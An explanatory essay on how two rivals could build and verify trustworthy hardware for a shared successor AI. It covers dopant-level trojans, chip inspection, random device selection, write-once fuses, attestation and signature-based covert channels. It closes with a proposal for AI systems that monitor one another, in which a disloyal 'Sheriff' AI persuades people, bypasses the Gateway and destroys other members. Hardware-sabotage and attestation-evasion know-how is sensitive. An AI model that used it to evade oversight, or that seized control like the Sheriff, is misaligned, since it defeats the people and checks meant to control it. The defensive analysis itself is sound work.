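A chip begins as a description of a circuit, written in a language much like a programming language. Design software turns the description into a layout, a drawing of every wire and transistor (a tiny electrically controlled switch). A factory makes stencils called masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon, layer by layer. It then cuts the silicon into chips, packages them and ships them.

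*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) lists three stages at which an attacker can interfere. During design, a hacker, a dishonest employee or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks can add something to the circuit. During manufacture, the factory can change the masks or the process. During assembly and shipping, someone can replace the finished chip with a doctored copy. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth stage, when the designer sends the layout to the factory. One person with access to the files could change them, and the rest of the factory would unknowingly make the altered chip.

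In 2013, Becker's team knew of no hardware trojans outside academic research, but counterfeit chips were already a problem. In 2010, US authorities charged a broker, VisionTech, with selling counterfeits, many of them meant for critical systems such as the brakes of high-speed trains.

Two rivals can treat the design stage much like software. They can agree on the circuit description, prove properties of it, and each use their own tools to check that the layout matches it. They can also compare hashes to confirm that the mask maker received the agreed layout file. But they can't hash a mask or a piece of silicon, so from mask-making onward they have to inspect the physical objects.

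### Trojans made by changing the doping

Factories add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. One type supplies extra electrons, and the other leaves gaps where electrons are missing. A transistor can switch because it has regions doped with each type side by side.

Becker and colleagues made trojans by changing only the dopants. Their simplest example is an inverter, a circuit of two transistors that outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 when its input is 1. One transistor connects the output to the power supply and the other connects it to ground. Swapping the type of dopant in a few places turns the first transistor into a permanent connection and cuts off the second, so the circuit always outputs 1. The wires and transistor outlines still match the original layout.

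The team then applied the method to a random number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The honest generator holds two secret 128-bit numbers and encrypts one with the other to produce its output, so an attacker has one chance in 2^128 of guessing it. The trojan fixes all of one number and all but n bits of the other at values the attacker knows. With n = 32, each output has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. The output still looks random, because encrypting inputs that differ by a single bit gives results with no visible connection. It passed the statistical tests that the US standards institute NIST publishes for such generators.

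The generator also tests itself at every start by running on a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. The attacker can defeat this test by trying a few billion fixed values in simulation until one gives the right checksum. The self-test then misses the trojan but still catches ordinary faults. If the successor had such a generator, B could guess every key it made.

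In a second, simulated design, the dopant changes altered only how much power two small parts of an encryption circuit used. Anyone who knew about the changes could work out the secret key by measuring the circuit's power use. No test of inputs and outputs could find this trojan, because the circuit's logic was unchanged.

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that a scanning electron microscope can reveal the dopants. A year earlier, Becker's team had argued that microscope images would not show them either, at least not reliably across a large chip. Inspectors would then have had no way to certify a "golden chip", a chip known to be clean, which many other tests need for comparison with suspect chips. The microscope fires electrons at a surface and counts those that come back. The count depends on the electric charge on the surface, which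 depends on the dopants underneath. In images of the paper's test chip, all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon differed in brightness.

The drawback is the cost. Inspectors have to photograph an extra layer, and telling all four combinations apart takes up to four times the magnification in each direction, and so up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 images at the lower magnification would cover one small encryption circuit, which makes about 1,200 at the higher one. Their chip also came from an old 180-nanometre process, with much larger features than current chips have. (The figure in nanometres labels a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means finer features.)

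### Comparing chips with their layouts

Most digital chips consist of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do one job, such as outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. An attacker can add a cell in an empty space or replace one cell with another. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) measured how well inspectors can find such changes on real chips from four generations of manufacturing.

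One team couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead. It made ten changes to each file, adding four cells and replacing six. A second team, which didn't know what had changed or where, then looked for differences between the files and the chips. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared each cell with others that the design file labelled as the same type.

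| Feature size | Cells on the chip | Changes made | Found | Missed | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 360 | 36 |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, some of them caused by dirt. A person would have to check each one, which is tedious but possible. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers hoped that a cleaner room and a better microscope would prevent these errors.

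Dorschel's team reanalysed the same images and found that better equipment would not be enough. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples to remove noise. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier search had missed. It gave fewer false alarms for replaced cells than the earlier search at 90 and 28 nanometres, slightly more at 40, and over 5,000 at 65, where it mistook bright specks for vias.

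But the original experiment made its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose them. Some cells with different functions have identical patterns of vias. Dorschel and colleagues found five such pairs in the 28-nanometre cell library and one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. At 65 nanometres, the closest pair scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of the lookalike pairs have opposite functions, such as a cell that passes its input on unchanged and one that inverts it.

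To find out what an attacker could do with these pairs, the team designed trojans for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre one, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. Any program could then read protected memory, including keys. The team did not manufacture these chips, and a simple test would expose the trojan by having a program try something forbidden. A version that stayed dormant until it received a trigger would need many more swaps.

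Designers can prevent this by avoiding the cells that have lookalikes, which at 28 nanometres meant excluding nine types. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from whatever it replaced. In the team's test design, the exclusion increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by only 0.022 per cent. Two rivals who design a chip together could adopt the same rule.

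But it only protects them against swaps within the library. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unrestricted control of the factory. The rivals therefore need to run the factory together as well as inspect what it produces.

### Opening some devices and using another

Detailed inspection also destroys the chip. X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but at the necessary resolution it has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging is gentler but much less sharp. For most purposes, A therefore has to open randomly chosen chips from the same batch instead of the one the successor will run on.

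Suppose the factory makes 200 chips, B alters 10 of them, and A opens 50 at random. Assume for now that opening an altered chip always exposes the change. The chance that the first altered chip goes unopened is 150/200. If it does, the chance for the second is 149/199, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives B about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding detection, so A will probably catch B. If B alters only one chip, however, that chance rises to 75 per cent, and A would have to open 190 of the 200 chips to bring it down to 5 per cent.

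An altered chip that escapes detection does harm only if the successor uses it. A successor that needs all 150 remaining chips is certain to include the altered one. If it needs just one, drawn at random, B's overall chance of success falls to 0.75/150, or 1 in 200. The rivals should therefore build more complete devices than they need, draw one for use and open all the others.

Let m be the number of devices, j the number that B alters, and s the chance that opening an altered device reveals the change. B succeeds if the draw selects an altered device, which has a chance of j/m, and if all the other altered devices pass inspection, which has a chance of (1 − s)^(j−1). B's chance of success is therefore

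(j/m)(1 − s)^(j−1).

With 20 devices, it works out as follows.

| Devices altered (j) | Success if s = 0.9 | Success if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 7.35% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.0025% | 6.0% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

When inspection is good (s above 0.5), B does best to alter a single device and hope that the draw selects it. B's chance of success is then 1/m, which the rivals can lower as far as they like by building more devices. When s is below 0.5, B does better to alter several. With 20 devices and s = 0.3, B's best chance is still only 7.35 per cent, so random selection can make up for a lot of bad inspection, though not for inspection that hardly ever works. At s = 0.05, B could alter all 20 devices and succeed 38 per cent of the time. If A doesn't know how to look for a trojan, s would be near 0.

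B also has to consider what it loses if A catches it. In the units used earlier, suppose that a successor secretly serving B is worth 90 to B, an honest one 50, and the conflict that follows discovery 35. Altering one device in 20 gives B a 5 per cent chance of gaining 40, worth 2 units on average, and a 0.95 × s chance of losing 15. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once s is above about 0.14.

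Suppose A starts out thinking there is an even chance that B altered one device. If s is 0.9 and the inspection finds no alteration, the chance that the device in use is the altered one falls to about 4 per cent. That is within the 7 per cent of doubt that A could allow for each of its five claims.

A can reduce the doubt further by measuring the power use and timing of all 20 devices before the draw. Once it has opened 19 and found them clean, their measurements can serve as the golden reference for the twentieth. This only helps against fairly large trojans, because Becker and colleagues report that such comparisons typically miss any trojan more than three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole circuit, such as two swapped cells among a million.

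### Who draws the lot

If B drew the lot alone, it could choose the device it had altered. The two sides can instead adapt the method described earlier for drawing a training seed. The devices are numbered from 0 to 19. Each side picks a number in that range, then they add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 20. If A picks 17 and B picks 9, the sum is 26 and the successor gets device 6.

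A again publishes the hash of its number first. With only 20 possible numbers, B could hash each one and see which matched, so A has to attach a long random string to its number before hashing and reveal both later. A should also throw dice or use another source of randomness it fully understands, because B might be able to predict the number if A's computer contained a doctored generator like the one in Becker's study.

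A still learns the result first, so it could refuse to reveal its number if the draw missed a device it had altered. The rivals can agree in advance that if either refuses, they will open all 20 devices, including any altered one, and whoever refused will pay.

The draw has to come after both sides have finished and numbered the devices, or B would know which one to alter. From then on, both sides have to guard the chosen device with seals, enclosures and watchers. Each side should also examine the opened devices with its own microscope, because B's could display a stored picture of a clean chip. Opening a device stops it from working, but both sides can still take turns photographing the exposed layer.

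### Measuring devices for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. A future treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. The warhead's radiation is good evidence, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets about its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, devices that measure the radiation, keep the data inside and display only "pass" or "fail".

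The host, who owns the warhead, has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the host can't control the result with a hidden switch. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, says in the university's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

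The UK–Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first project in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them jointly developed an information barrier. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes its two prototypes. The first detected cobalt-60, a substitute for the radioactive materials in a warhead. The second was designed to measure the ratio of two forms of plutonium. The partners published the software and circuit diagrams, and used a simple commercial 8-bit microcontroller running at 16 megahertz. Both sides can study the published design, but they still have to find out whether a particular microcontroller matches it.

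Other prototypes were more complicated. One American system used five computers, and the system that followed it ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser conclude that after thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a device that satisfied both host and inspector. This is discouraging for joint construction, but the rivals can inspect their hardware more freely. An inspector may want to take the device apart after the measurement, when the host fears that it still contains secret data. The successor AI's hardware contains no secrets until the rivals load them, so both sides can take apart as many spare devices as they like.

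Random selection is also useful in verifying warheads. Some information barriers compare a warhead with a recorded reference, called a template, which must come from a real warhead. The inspector can choose that warhead at random from those mounted on missiles, since a host would be reluctant to put fakes on its own missiles.

### A processor with 4,237 transistors

Glaser's group first tried to simplify modern electronics. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes the resulting prototype, the IBX, as a cheap platform with as few components as possible, on which other researchers could compare methods. The IBX still ran Linux on an 866-megahertz processor. For its replacement, the IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s with a 1970s processor, the MOS 6502. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 megahertz.

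They argue that the chip can be trusted because it is so limited that it has little room for a hidden function, and because it's implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a trojan to defeat a measuring device that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from individual transistors, so the inspector and the host have an independent description to check the chip against.

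In the test, a block of cobalt-60 sources represented a genuine warhead, and the same sources with a little caesium-137 added represented a fake. For each measurement, the device recorded 262,144 gamma rays, sorted them into 12 energy ranges and calculated how far the counts differed from the template, which took two to three minutes. Each object was measured 150 times, and the two sets of results did not overlap. The program took up about 4,000 bytes.

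The second reason depends on the chip really being old. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, and someone could put a modern chip in an old package. The original chip measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres, an area that would hold about 25 million cells at the density of Puschner's 28-nanometre chip. That is enough to imitate a 6502 and perform many other functions. Kütt and Glaser plan to study ways to confirm a chip's age, and to compare it with the known circuit by X-ray microscopy. The IBX II also needs two newly built circuit cards, including a commercial high-voltage module that they say would be easy to replace with simpler parts.

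### How much computing power the successor needs

A 6502 can add up gamma rays, but it is too slow and can address too little memory to run a capable neural network. The largest language model in the experiments of Souly and colleagues has 13 billion weights, and a model that size needs roughly one multiplication per weight to produce one word fragment. The 6502 has no multiplication instruction, so it has to multiply by repeated shifting and adding, which takes around 100 clock cycles. At a million cycles a second, each word fragment would take about 15 days. The weights would also need about 200,000 times the 64 kilobytes of memory that the chip can address.

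Using many old chips at once would not solve the problem. Producing one word fragment per second would take about 1.3 million of them, not counting the memory and the wiring between them. The rivals would have to establish the age of every chip, and because the successor would use them all, it would be certain to include any that had been altered.

Chips made with a somewhat older process are a better compromise. Puschner's 90-nanometre chip held about 217,000 cells per square millimetre, and the 28-nanometre one about 1.5 million. A 90-nanometre design would therefore take up about seven times the area, and it would be somewhat slower and use more energy. But inspectors found every change on chips of this kind, provided that the designers avoided the one pair of identical cells.

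The most advanced chips are much harder to inspect. The largest AI processors measure about 800 square millimetres. Puschner's images of a 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours for just under one square millimetre. Even at that pace, a single microscope would need nearly three and a half years to photograph one of the largest processors. Many microscopes could share the work, but these processors also have far finer features, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as features shrink.

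How much the rivals need trusted hardware depends on whether they choose a merged goal or a fixed treaty. A successor with a merged goal would need more hardware than anyone could inspect thoroughly, but a very simple processor could run a treaty program that checks signatures and approves or blocks transfers. If a neural network advises that program, the network could run on fast, untrusted modern chips, as long as the program runs on the slower, trusted processor and can reject the network's advice.

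## Write-once memory, keys and proof of what is running

After the draw, A and B have one clean device that is still blank, 19 opened ones, and a treaty program whose hash they both know. They have to load the program onto the clean device, give the device a secret key, and close every route by which someone could later change the program or the key. They also need to be able to check remotely, at any time, that the device is still running the agreed program.

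### Memory that nobody can rewrite

Engineers use write-once memory instead of disks or flash chips, because anyone who can write to those once can write to them again. They can turn a row of write-once bits into a counter.

| Memory | When it gets its contents | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | During manufacture | Nothing, unless someone alters the chip itself |
| Fuses | At first start-up or later | A 0 can become a 1, but a 1 can't become a 0 |
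| Fuse counter | During use, one fuse at a time | The count can rise but not fall |

Mask ROM is memory whose contents are part of the chip's layout. The factory prints each bit as a connection that is either present or absent. Pigweed, an open-source software project for small devices, classes code in mask ROM as hardware, because nobody is meant to be able to change it after manufacture. All 20 devices carry the same ROM, so if A photographs it in the 19 opened devices and finds the agreed bits, that is good evidence about the twentieth. (A and B should choose a ROM that stores its bits in metal connections. Some types store them in the dopants, which are harder to photograph.)

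A secret can't go in the ROM, since the inspectors would read it in the first device they opened. It has to go in fuses, tiny elements in the chip that start as 0 and that an electric pulse changes to 1. Unlike a write to flash, this change can't be reversed, according to OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, but its fuse block is proprietary, so rivals who want to compare every part of the chip with an agreed layout would have to design their own fuse block.

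A fuse counter is a row of fuses that a device burns one at a time, and its value is the number burnt so far. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a chip that moves through a series of states, from factory testing to normal use. Moving to certain states requires a secret token, and the design allows 24 changes or attempts in total. The chip raises the count before it checks the token, because otherwise an attacker could cut the power after each wrong guess, before the count went up, and keep guessing indefinitely. However, B could deliberately use up the count by submitting wrong tokens, which would freeze the device in its current state. The successor should therefore accept such requests only while both sides are present.

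### A blank fuse can still burn

Write-once memory can still be altered. Suppose four fuses store the largest transfer that the successor may make without a special check, and the agreed limit is 5, or 0101 in binary. Burning the first fuse changes its 0 to a 1, which raises the limit to 1101, or 13.

The standard defence is to store each bit together with its complement. The pair 01 stands for 0, and the pair 10 stands for 1. The limit of 5 becomes 01 10 01 10. To turn the first 0 into a 1, B would have to change 01 into 10, but one fuse of the pair has already burnt and can't recover. B can only burn the other one, which gives 11. The start-up code treats 11 as proof of interference and halts. It also rejects 00 wherever a bit should already be stored.

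This doubles the number of fuses, so a 256-bit hash takes 512. A shorter code stores the hash once, followed by a nine-bit count of its zeros, and takes 265 fuses. Burning a fuse in the hash lowers the true count of zeros, while burning one in the stored count raises the stored number, so the two no longer match.

Storing a bit in several identical fuses does not have the same effect, because someone who can burn one fuse can usually burn them all. The copies do protect against a faulty fuse. CHIPS Alliance, a group that develops open-source chip designs, uses three fuses per bit for one setting in its Caliptra root of trust.

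Some values have to change after manufacture, and designers can plan those changes in advance. In OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces*, burning more fuses can turn each word that records the chip's state into the next planned word while keeping its error-checking bits consistent. In Open Secura, another open-source hardware project, a device that has gone from state A to state B can likewise go on to C but never back to A.

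Blank space is another weakness. If the successor logs its transfers in write-once memory, B can't alter an entry, but it could add a false one in the pairs that still read 00. *Tamper-Evident, History-Independent, Subliminal-Free Data Structures on PROM Storage* (Molnar, Kohno and colleagues, 2006) describes the same problem in voting machines, where someone may try to add votes to the memory after the election has ended. A simple remedy is to burn all remaining blank pairs to 11 when the log closes.

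In every case, B can still ruin the device by burning a fuse at random. That would stop the successor from working but wouldn't make it serve B.

### Measuring software before it runs

The treaty program is too large for the ROM and may need corrections, so it has to sit in ordinary storage. The ROM should hold only a loader, a short program that runs first, checks the other software and starts it. The loader computes a hash of each piece of software before that piece can run, and it combines the hashes in a register, a small store inside the chip. Software can't write to the register directly. It can only trigger this operation:

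new register = H(old register ‖ H(component)).

The register starts at zero. After the loader processes the treaty program T and its settings S, the register contains H(H(0 ‖ H(T)) ‖ H(S)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. A can calculate this value on its own computer.

If B replaces T with another program, the loader adds that program's hash to the register before the program starts. The program can then add entries, but it can't remove its own hash. To bring the register back to the expected value, it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one.

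Many computers keep such registers in a separate security chip called a TPM. According to the *DICE Security Guide*, a TPM can also sign the contents of its registers. Mihalcea's slide presentation on start-up designs describes the TPM as hardened, but too expensive for the simplest devices and open to some physical attacks.

A cheaper scheme, DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), needs no separate chip. It derives a device's keys from a secret built into the hardware and from the first software the device loads. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security standards, sets out the steps in *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024).

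1. When the device restarts, a small permanent component, the engine, hashes the first piece of software, L.
2. The engine combines the hash with the device secret U to get a new secret, C = HMAC(U, H(L)). HMAC is a way of hashing data together with a key, so that nobody without the key can calculate the result or work back to the key.
3. The engine erases every trace of U from working memory and blocks access to it until the next restart.
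4. The engine starts L and gives it C.

If B replaces L with other software, that software receives a different secret and cannot calculate C or any key that L derived from C. A valid signature made with such a key is therefore evidence that the device started the right software, provided that L never leaked C. Protecting U is even more important, because all the other keys are derived from it. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* requires that changeable software never have access to U.

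The standard permits either an immutable engine or one that the manufacturer can update. Because the engine doesn't measure itself, an update to it normally leaves C unchanged, and customers have to trust the manufacturer's update process. Rivals can't accept this, because if B controlled the updates, it could replace the engine with one that leaked U, and the device would still produce the expected signatures. A and B therefore need an immutable engine, in mask ROM.

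### Who should know the device's secret

In commercial products, the manufacturer usually supplies U. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* says the production process typically writes a random value into fuses. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that the manufacturer or the owner may know the value, depending on how it got there. If B's equipment wrote the value, B could keep a copy and calculate C and every key derived from it. B could then run any program it liked on its own computer and sign a statement that the computer was the successor running the treaty program.

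The device could instead generate U internally, so that neither side saw it. But its random number generator could be doctored, like the one that Becker and colleagues designed. B could then find U by deriving the public key for each value that the generator can produce and comparing it with the key that the successor publishes.

The best arrangement is to make U jointly. A chooses a random 256-bit number a, B chooses b, and the device generates a third number, d. The device then sets U = H(a ‖ b ‖ d), and neither side ever holds the result. If B has doctored the generator and can guess d, it still can't calculate U without knowing a. B has the same protection if A did the doctoring. Each side should enter its number through its own cable and socket, so that the other can't read it on the way. Both should destroy their numbers afterwards, because a thief who stole a and b could calculate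 U if d were guessable.

A joint secret remains safe only if the hardware doesn't leak it, and the evidence for that comes from the 19 opened devices. (Another approach spreads shares of a key over many devices, so that no single one holds all of it.)

### The first start-up

With these parts in place, A and B can bring the chosen device into service.

1. Both sides examine the seals, make sure that the device has no network connection, and switch it on. The permanent code confirms that the fuses reserved for U are blank.
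2. Each side enters its random number. The device adds its own, calculates U, and burns U into the fuses with each bit's complement.
3. The device burns a lock fuse that cuts off the writing circuit for those fuses. It burns another to disable the debug port, a connection through which engineers can read a chip's memory during testing.
4. A and B load the treaty program. The loader checks that both have signed it, and burns the first fuse of a counter to record version 1.
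5. The loader derives a key pair from C and displays the public key. A and B each sign a certificate stating that this key belongs to the device they built together.
6. They restart the device and confirm that it displays the same public key. They also offer it a test program that only one of them has signed, which the loader should reject.

Rivals would have to leave out some features that ordinary customers want. OpenTitan's chip, for example, never locks the fuses that record its state, because the owner may need to put it into a repair state years later. CHIPS Alliance's open design goes further. Its *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* provides commands for writing individual fuses after a device has left the factory. Both features make maintenance easier, but they would give B a way into a device that was supposed to be finished. The successor should have neither, so if it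 breaks, A and B will have to build another.

### One full exchange

Suppose some months later A wants to know what the successor is running. A and B carry out the following exchange, in which the signed statement is the attestation.

1. A sends a new random number, n_A, and B sends n_B.
2. The successor restarts. Its loader hashes the treaty program and settings to get the measurement M. It checks both signatures on the program, and confirms that the version number v is not lower than the fuse counter.
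3. The loader generates a temporary key pair. It sets the private key aside for the treaty program and keeps the public key, P, for the statement.
4. The loader uses the device key to sign the statement (n_A, n_B, M, v, P). It erases the device key from working memory and starts the treaty program.
5. The successor sends the signed statement to both sides, with the two certificates for the device key.
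6. A checks that the device key has a certificate that A itself signed, that the signature on the statement is valid, and that the statement contains n_A. It compares M with the value it calculated from its own copy of the program, and v with the current version. B does the same with its own number and certificate.
7. From then on, the successor signs its messages with the temporary key, and A accepts only messages that match P.

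Each of these items prevents a particular fraud. Without the random numbers, B could record an honest statement on Monday, load different software on Tuesday, and send A the recording, whose signature would still be valid. With a new 256-bit number each time, an old recording has practically no chance of containing the right one.

The version counter prevents either side from reloading old software that both once approved. Suppose version 3 had a bug that let B take resources it wasn't entitled to, and both sides signed version 4 to fix it. Their signatures on version 3 would still be valid, so without the counter B could reload it right after A's inspection, and A wouldn't notice until the next one. With the counter at 4, the loader won't start version 3, even between inspections.

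If A didn't check who had certified the key, B could fake the statement without using the successor. B could generate a key pair on its own computer and sign a statement containing A's random number, the correct M and the current version. The signature would be valid, and only the missing certificate would reveal that the key belonged to another machine.

The temporary key prevents B from acting as a go-between. Without it, B could pass A's random number to the real successor, return the genuine statement, and then answer A's later messages itself.

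The exchange is limited because M describes the software only at the moment of loading. If B later exploits a bug to change the program in working memory, M stays the same. A restart clears working memory and reloads the stored program, so regular restarts limit how long such a change can last, but they don't remove the bug.

### Sensors on the other side's territory

The United States and the Soviet Union faced much the same problem in treaty monitoring. A country that agrees to stop nuclear tests (the host) may let its rival (the monitor) place seismic sensors on its territory. The monitor wants to be sure that the host can't forge the readings, and the host wants to be sure that the sensors report only the agreed readings.

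Gustavus Simmons worked on this at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how public-key cryptography meets both demands. The sensor encrypts each reading with a secret key, and the host has the matching decryption key. The host can therefore read each message before sending it on, but can't produce one. In the paper's example, a message consists of 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros, encrypted as one 64-bit block. A block made up at random has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

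If both sides used a single secret key instead, the host could not have the key in advance, because it could then forge messages. The host would have to forward each message unread and get the key afterwards, when any hidden message would already have left the country.

Simmons's later paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes combining two or more authentication channels, one from each participant. Each participant needs to trust only its own channel. An undetectable forgery requires all of them to work together, and no participant can undermine the others' confidence by acting alone. For the successor, every report would carry two signatures, one from a unit that A built and one from a unit that B built. A would then have good evidence that a report was genuine even if it distrusted the jointly made key. But Simmons assumed that the sensors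 worked and considered only the manipulation of their data, so the rivals would still have to inspect the device that produces the reports.

### Messages hidden in signatures

A unit that one side built can also leak the other side's secrets. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan that the United States was considering in 1978. It would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In ScienceBlogs' retelling, *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), trucks would constantly move 100 missiles, or dummy loads, from silo to silo. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", together with a cryptographic code from a module that the Soviet Union had built. If more than 100 units reported a missile, the United States was cheating.

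Simmons realised that the code could carry extra information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so a few hidden bits in each report could reveal the location of every missile and make a surprise attack possible. The US National Security Agency accepted the theory but thought the problem would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Some of the history is doubtful. A reader told ScienceBlogs that the arms treaty in question did not limit Minuteman missiles in this way, and that Simmons may have confused them with the later MX missile.

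The trick is possible whenever one message has more than one valid encryption or signature. Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's decryption key works for both. The host decrypts each message and finds exactly the agreed reading. The monitor, who knows both encryption keys, can also see which one the sensor used, and so learns one extra bit per message.

Digital signatures can hide much more. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer publishes a prime number p, a base w, and k = w^u mod p, where u is the private key and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, calculates x = w^r mod p, and finds the y for which

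m = ux + ry mod (p − 1).

The signature consists of x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that w^m and k^x · x^y leave the same remainder after division by p. A dishonest signer sets r to the secret message instead of a random number.

As an example with small numbers, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 6, so k = 8. To sign the message 11 and hide the number 7 in the signature, the signer sets r = 7, which gives x = 17 and y = 9. The signature passes the check because both sides equal 22 mod 23. An accomplice who knows u can recover the 7 by computing (11 − 6 × 17) ÷ 9 mod 22, while everyone else sees an ordinary signature.

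In this version, the accomplice needs the private key. A signer who doesn't share the key can still try different values of r until ten chosen bits of x match the hidden message, which takes about 1,000 attempts. In *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), Simmons concluded that DSA, a widely used relative of ElGamal, offered the best conditions yet found for hidden messages. By 1998, the capacity had grown from a couple of bits to potentially a couple of hundred.

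B could use this against the successor by doctoring the part of the chip that makes signatures. Each attestation could then carry ten bits of U, and B would have all 256 bits after 26 attestations. The remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, as some forms of RSA do. When A checks such a signature, it also confirms that the signer could not have chosen a different one. Requiring the signer to calculate r by a fixed rule isn't enough, because A can't see whether the signer followed the rule. The timing of the messages could still carry a few bits, so the successor should send them on a fixed schedule.

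### Who can change the software

Making code immutable prevents harmful changes but also prevents corrections. The engine and the loader have to be immutable, so they should be short enough for both sides to prove correct. The treaty program is longer and will probably contain mistakes.

The natural rule is that the loader accepts a new version only if both A and B have signed it, which gives each side a veto. If a bug harms both, they should be able to agree on a correction, although either may hold out for something in return. Agreement is harder if the bug benefits one side. Suppose a bug moves 10 units from A to B, so A has 40 and B has 60. B has no reason to sign the correction, and A would be willing to give B almost 10 units for its signature.

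A second rule could weaken the veto by letting the loader also accept an unsigned new version if it comes with a formal proof that it meets the specification both sides originally approved. B then couldn't block the correction of an ordinary programming mistake. The loader would need a proof checker, which would make the immutable part longer, and a flaw in the checker would let anyone replace the program. The rule also wouldn't help with a mistake in the specification itself, such as a register that leaves out new factories.

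Under DICE, updating the first measured software also changes C and every key derived from it. Electronic Design's *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products* presents this as an advantage, because a correction automatically gives the device new keys after a leak. For the successor, though, new keys would make the existing certificates useless, and A and B would have to issue new ones. The Trusted Computing Group's standard lets a manufacturer put the first measured software in ROM or fuses, which gives the device a lasting identity. That is better for the successor, even though a leaked device key would then mean building a new device.

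In Dai's version of the proposal, both rivals shut down at the handover, so nobody is left to sign anything. Any error in the specification becomes permanent unless the treaty says who may correct it.

### A Gateway and a Sheriff

The 2018 LessWrong post *Trustworthy Computing* applies similar rules to a larger group, a hypothetical "posse" of about 20 AI systems that have agreed not to improve themselves as fast as they can and want to stop anyone who does. None of them trusts the others to police the agreement, so they divide that work among programs with limited tasks.

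- The Gateway decides which programs may run on the group's shared computers. It follows fixed rules and needs no great intelligence.
- A Monitor can read the inner workings of one member and checks that it keeps to the agreed standards.
- The Watcher looks for signs of AI activity on computers outside the Gateway's control.
- A Sheriff investigates a suspected breach, proposes a response and, if the group approves, carries it out.

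To admit a new member, the group writes a Monitor for it with a fixed computing allowance and lifespan. Everyone, including the new member, inspects the Monitor's code. They then all sign a message that identifies the Monitor by its hash and approves its allowance. The Gateway starts the Monitor, which generates its own key pair. The new member writes a version of itself that others can read and gives the Monitor access to it. If this version meets the standards, the Gateway starts it on the shared computers. Shortly before the Monitor's time runs out, a more capable one replaces it, so that the member can't become too capable for its Monitor to inspect.

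The Watcher needs to be a full AI because its task never ends, so it has its own Monitor. The members keep it capable by donating parts of their own code, perhaps months out of date, and they test the combined code before using it. They could also run several Watchers built from different donations.

The Sheriff is the hardest part. If an AI seizes all the computing power it can and improves itself without limit, the Sheriff has to improve faster to catch it. The Sheriff may then become too complex for any member or Monitor to understand, and the group has to rely on it to shut itself down afterwards. A disloyal Sheriff could instead persuade people to give it all the shared computers, bypass the Gateway, and destroy the remaining members along with the culprit.

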